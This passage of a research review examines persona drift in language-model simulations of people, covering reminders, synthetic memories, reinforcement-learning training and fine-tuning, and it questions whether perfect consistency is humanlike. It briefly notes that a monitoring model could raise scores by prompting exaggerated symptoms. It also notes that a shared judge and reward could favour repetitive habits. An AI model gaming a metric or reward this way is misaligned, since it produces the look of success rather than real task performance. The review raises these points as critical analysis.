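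After every four turns, the four models rated that stretch of conversation on 18 symptoms, such as losing things or interrupting. They scored each symptom from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54. The raters did not see the persona.

The researchers varied what the reminder contained and when the student received it. The reminder was either two general sentences about staying in character, the full persona, or a new instruction written for the situation. To write the new instruction, a monitoring model compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones and described what the student should show more or less of. Reminders came either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or only when the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its starting value. Each reminder stayed in the prompt for only one reply.

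| Reminder | Timing | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences | When drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | When drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | When drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

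Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the period after turn 8, because no reminder came before then. Over the whole conversation, the specific instructions reduced the fall by 61%, from 19.9 points to 7.7.

Reminding students of their persona only after their behaviour had drifted was not reliably better overall than reminding them on a fixed schedule. It did not reduce the number of reminders either, since students who received the general sentences or the full persona this way typically got four or five instead of three.

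The full persona worked somewhat better than the two general sentences, but its effect was brief. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average over a stretch with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over a stretch without one. (The second figure includes the steep early fall.)

The success of the specific instructions suggests that distance from the persona isn't the whole problem, because the full persona was just as close to the next reply. A model may have the description in its prompt but fail to work out what it implies for, say, a conversation about group work. Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that fit this idea, in which models described their persona correctly when asked but drifted from it in their spontaneous behaviour.

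However, the monitoring model was given ratings of the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success. It could raise the score by telling the student to fidget or lose a worksheet, whether or not the conversation became more realistic. Its target was also the student's score at turn 4, so if the symptoms were exaggerated at the start, the exaggerated score would become the target.

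A score may fall for reasons other than drift. A real student who has just told a friend about the lost homework and the daydreaming might then talk about lunch. Leins and colleagues had no conversations with real students for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27.5 to 7.6 a person would also show.

### Synthetic life memories

A reminder repeats a description, whereas a memory can supply a reason for acting in character. Tang and Guo (2026), in *MemoryForge*, turn a short persona into an invented life story from which the agent retrieves whatever suits the situation. Their software works in three steps:

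1. It fills in the person's background, including family and friends, and summarises what was happening in the world in each year of their life.
2. It chooses milestones that would lead to the person described and divides the life into periods around them.
3. It writes memories at three levels of detail: a summary of each period, descriptions of recurring events, and full scenes with dialogue and private thoughts.

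The software writes no memories from before the age of three, and most of the full scenes come from the last five years. If Joan's persona described her as careful with money, the software might invent a memory of the winter when her father's pay stopped. A question about a loan would then retrieve that memory rather than one about the church choir.

On PersonaGym, a benchmark of 10,000 questions to 200 personas, two models rated the answers from 1 to 5. With GPT-5.4-mini, the average rating was 4.14 for the short persona, 4.35 for a backstory in the style of *Anthology* and 4.61 with memories. With a small Gemini model, the corresponding ratings were 4.54, 4.62 and 4.71.

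Most of GPT's gain came from its manner of speaking, which rose from 2.27 to 4.26, while its rating for consistency with the persona rose only from 4.32 to 4.55. PersonaGym measures how well answers suit a description. It doesn't test whether the answers match those of real people or whether an agent keeps its persona over a long conversation.

A second benchmark, SimulatorArena, does use conversations with real users. A model was used to distinguish these conversations from simulated ones. When the simulation used synthetic memories, the model's accuracy was within one percentage point of chance. With the short persona, it was 5 points from chance for GPT and 11 for Gemini. The published figures imply about 102 judgements per condition, so a difference of 4 points could easily be luck.

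Synthetic memories would be risky in a digital twin. If the software added a made-up bankruptcy to account for the real Joan's caution, her twin might give consistent but wrong answers to every question about debt.

### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues also tried to remove drift by training Llama-8B, first to imitate about 39,000 lines of simulated conversation. They then compared further training on a fixed set of lines marked as good or bad with reinforcement learning, in which the model held new conversations and received a reward for each reply that the judge rated as consistent with the persona. The table shows agreement with the prompt.

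| Training | Stranger | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 82% | 66% |
| Imitation only | 98% | 83% | 56% |
| Imitation, then marked lines | 97% | 59% | 34% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 98% | 99% | 90% |

Abdulhai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that inconsistency fell by over 55%. The share of inconsistent replies in the table fell by more than that, from 34% to 10% for the patient and by about 95% for the other two roles.

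Reinforcement learning improved consistency for the student and the patient but added almost nothing for the stranger, where imitating sample conversations was enough. Some of those conversations came from Mistral-7B, which already scored 96% as a stranger, so Llama may have learned the role by copying a more consistent model.

The same judge supplied the training rewards and the final scores, which favours any habit it scores highly. A patient who mentioned her insomnia in every reply could score 100%. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of a small sample supported the improvement. They tested the trained model in new conversations but with personas used in training, so it is unclear how well it would play new ones.

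Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, fine-tuned three models to write a given speaker's next contribution, using 1.72 million words of transcripts from an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. The prompt-only versions received a detailed persona, with a profile drawn from the speaker's 25 longest speeches, sample remarks and figures on habits such as how often the speaker asked questions, along with the meeting's topics.

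The models then simulated whole meetings. To measure drift, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the real speakers and compared how often it identified the right speaker in the first and last tenth of each simulated meeting.

| Model | Right speaker, prompt-only | Right speaker, fine-tuned | Change during meeting, prompt-only | Change during meeting, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
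| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 23% | −18 points | −5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20% | 28% | −4 points | −9 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 15% | 31% | −10 points | +10 points |

Fine-tuning made the remarks more recognisable in all three models, but it reduced drift in only two. The pattern was similar when the researchers also labelled each remark with its purpose, such as proposing a motion. Neither version drifted much on another measure, whether a remark could plausibly have come from the speaker. The changes are averages over just three institutions and vary widely between them.

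The models saw at most the last 1,024 tokens of a meeting, so the persona's share of the input stopped shrinking early. Two prompt-only models still lost much of their resemblance to the speakers, possibly because generic remarks encouraged more generic remarks. Part of the fall may also come from the openings, where members introduce themselves and are easier to recognise.

Removing the persona profile harmed the prompt-only models much more than the fine-tuned ones, which had already learned how particular people speak. This fine-tuning requires a long record of each person, which a researcher simulating strangers rarely has.

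### Why a constant agent may be less human

The three checks by Abdulhai and colleagues all treat perfect consistency as the ideal, but the retest in the interview study showed that people are not perfectly consistent. An agent that never changed an answer would be more consistent than the people it simulated, and a group of such agents could add to the uniformity already found in simulated customers.

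People's moods also change with events, so an emotion written into the prompt at the start of a task should not necessarily last until the end. People change their stories too. Joan might tell a therapist that she left the choir because of her shifts, then admit half an hour later that she had quarrelled with the director. The check between lines would count this as a contradiction, although many patients hold something back at first.

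One of the published conversations shows how a consistency score can penalise a believable change. The patient is Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. He brushes off the therapist's first questions, but after several more he admits he is afraid people will find out he isn't as composed as he pretends. The judge marked this reply as inconsistent with his persona. A model trained on such judgements would learn never to let Henry open up, so a therapist tested on him could not succeed.

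Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. A fixed character can still be useful, for example to give several AI tutors the same stubborn pupil. But if the aim is to imitate real people, the target should be the score they get, not 100%. If real patients' remarks fit a description written before the session 80% of the time, an agent that scored 75% would be closer to them than one that scored 90%.

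The changes also have to come at the right moments, so matching that rate would not be enough either. Joan's instant recovery after one breathing exercise and Henry's admission after several questions asked patiently each count as one inconsistent reply. Telling drift from human change would require records of real sessions that show how often patients changed and what they said beforehand.
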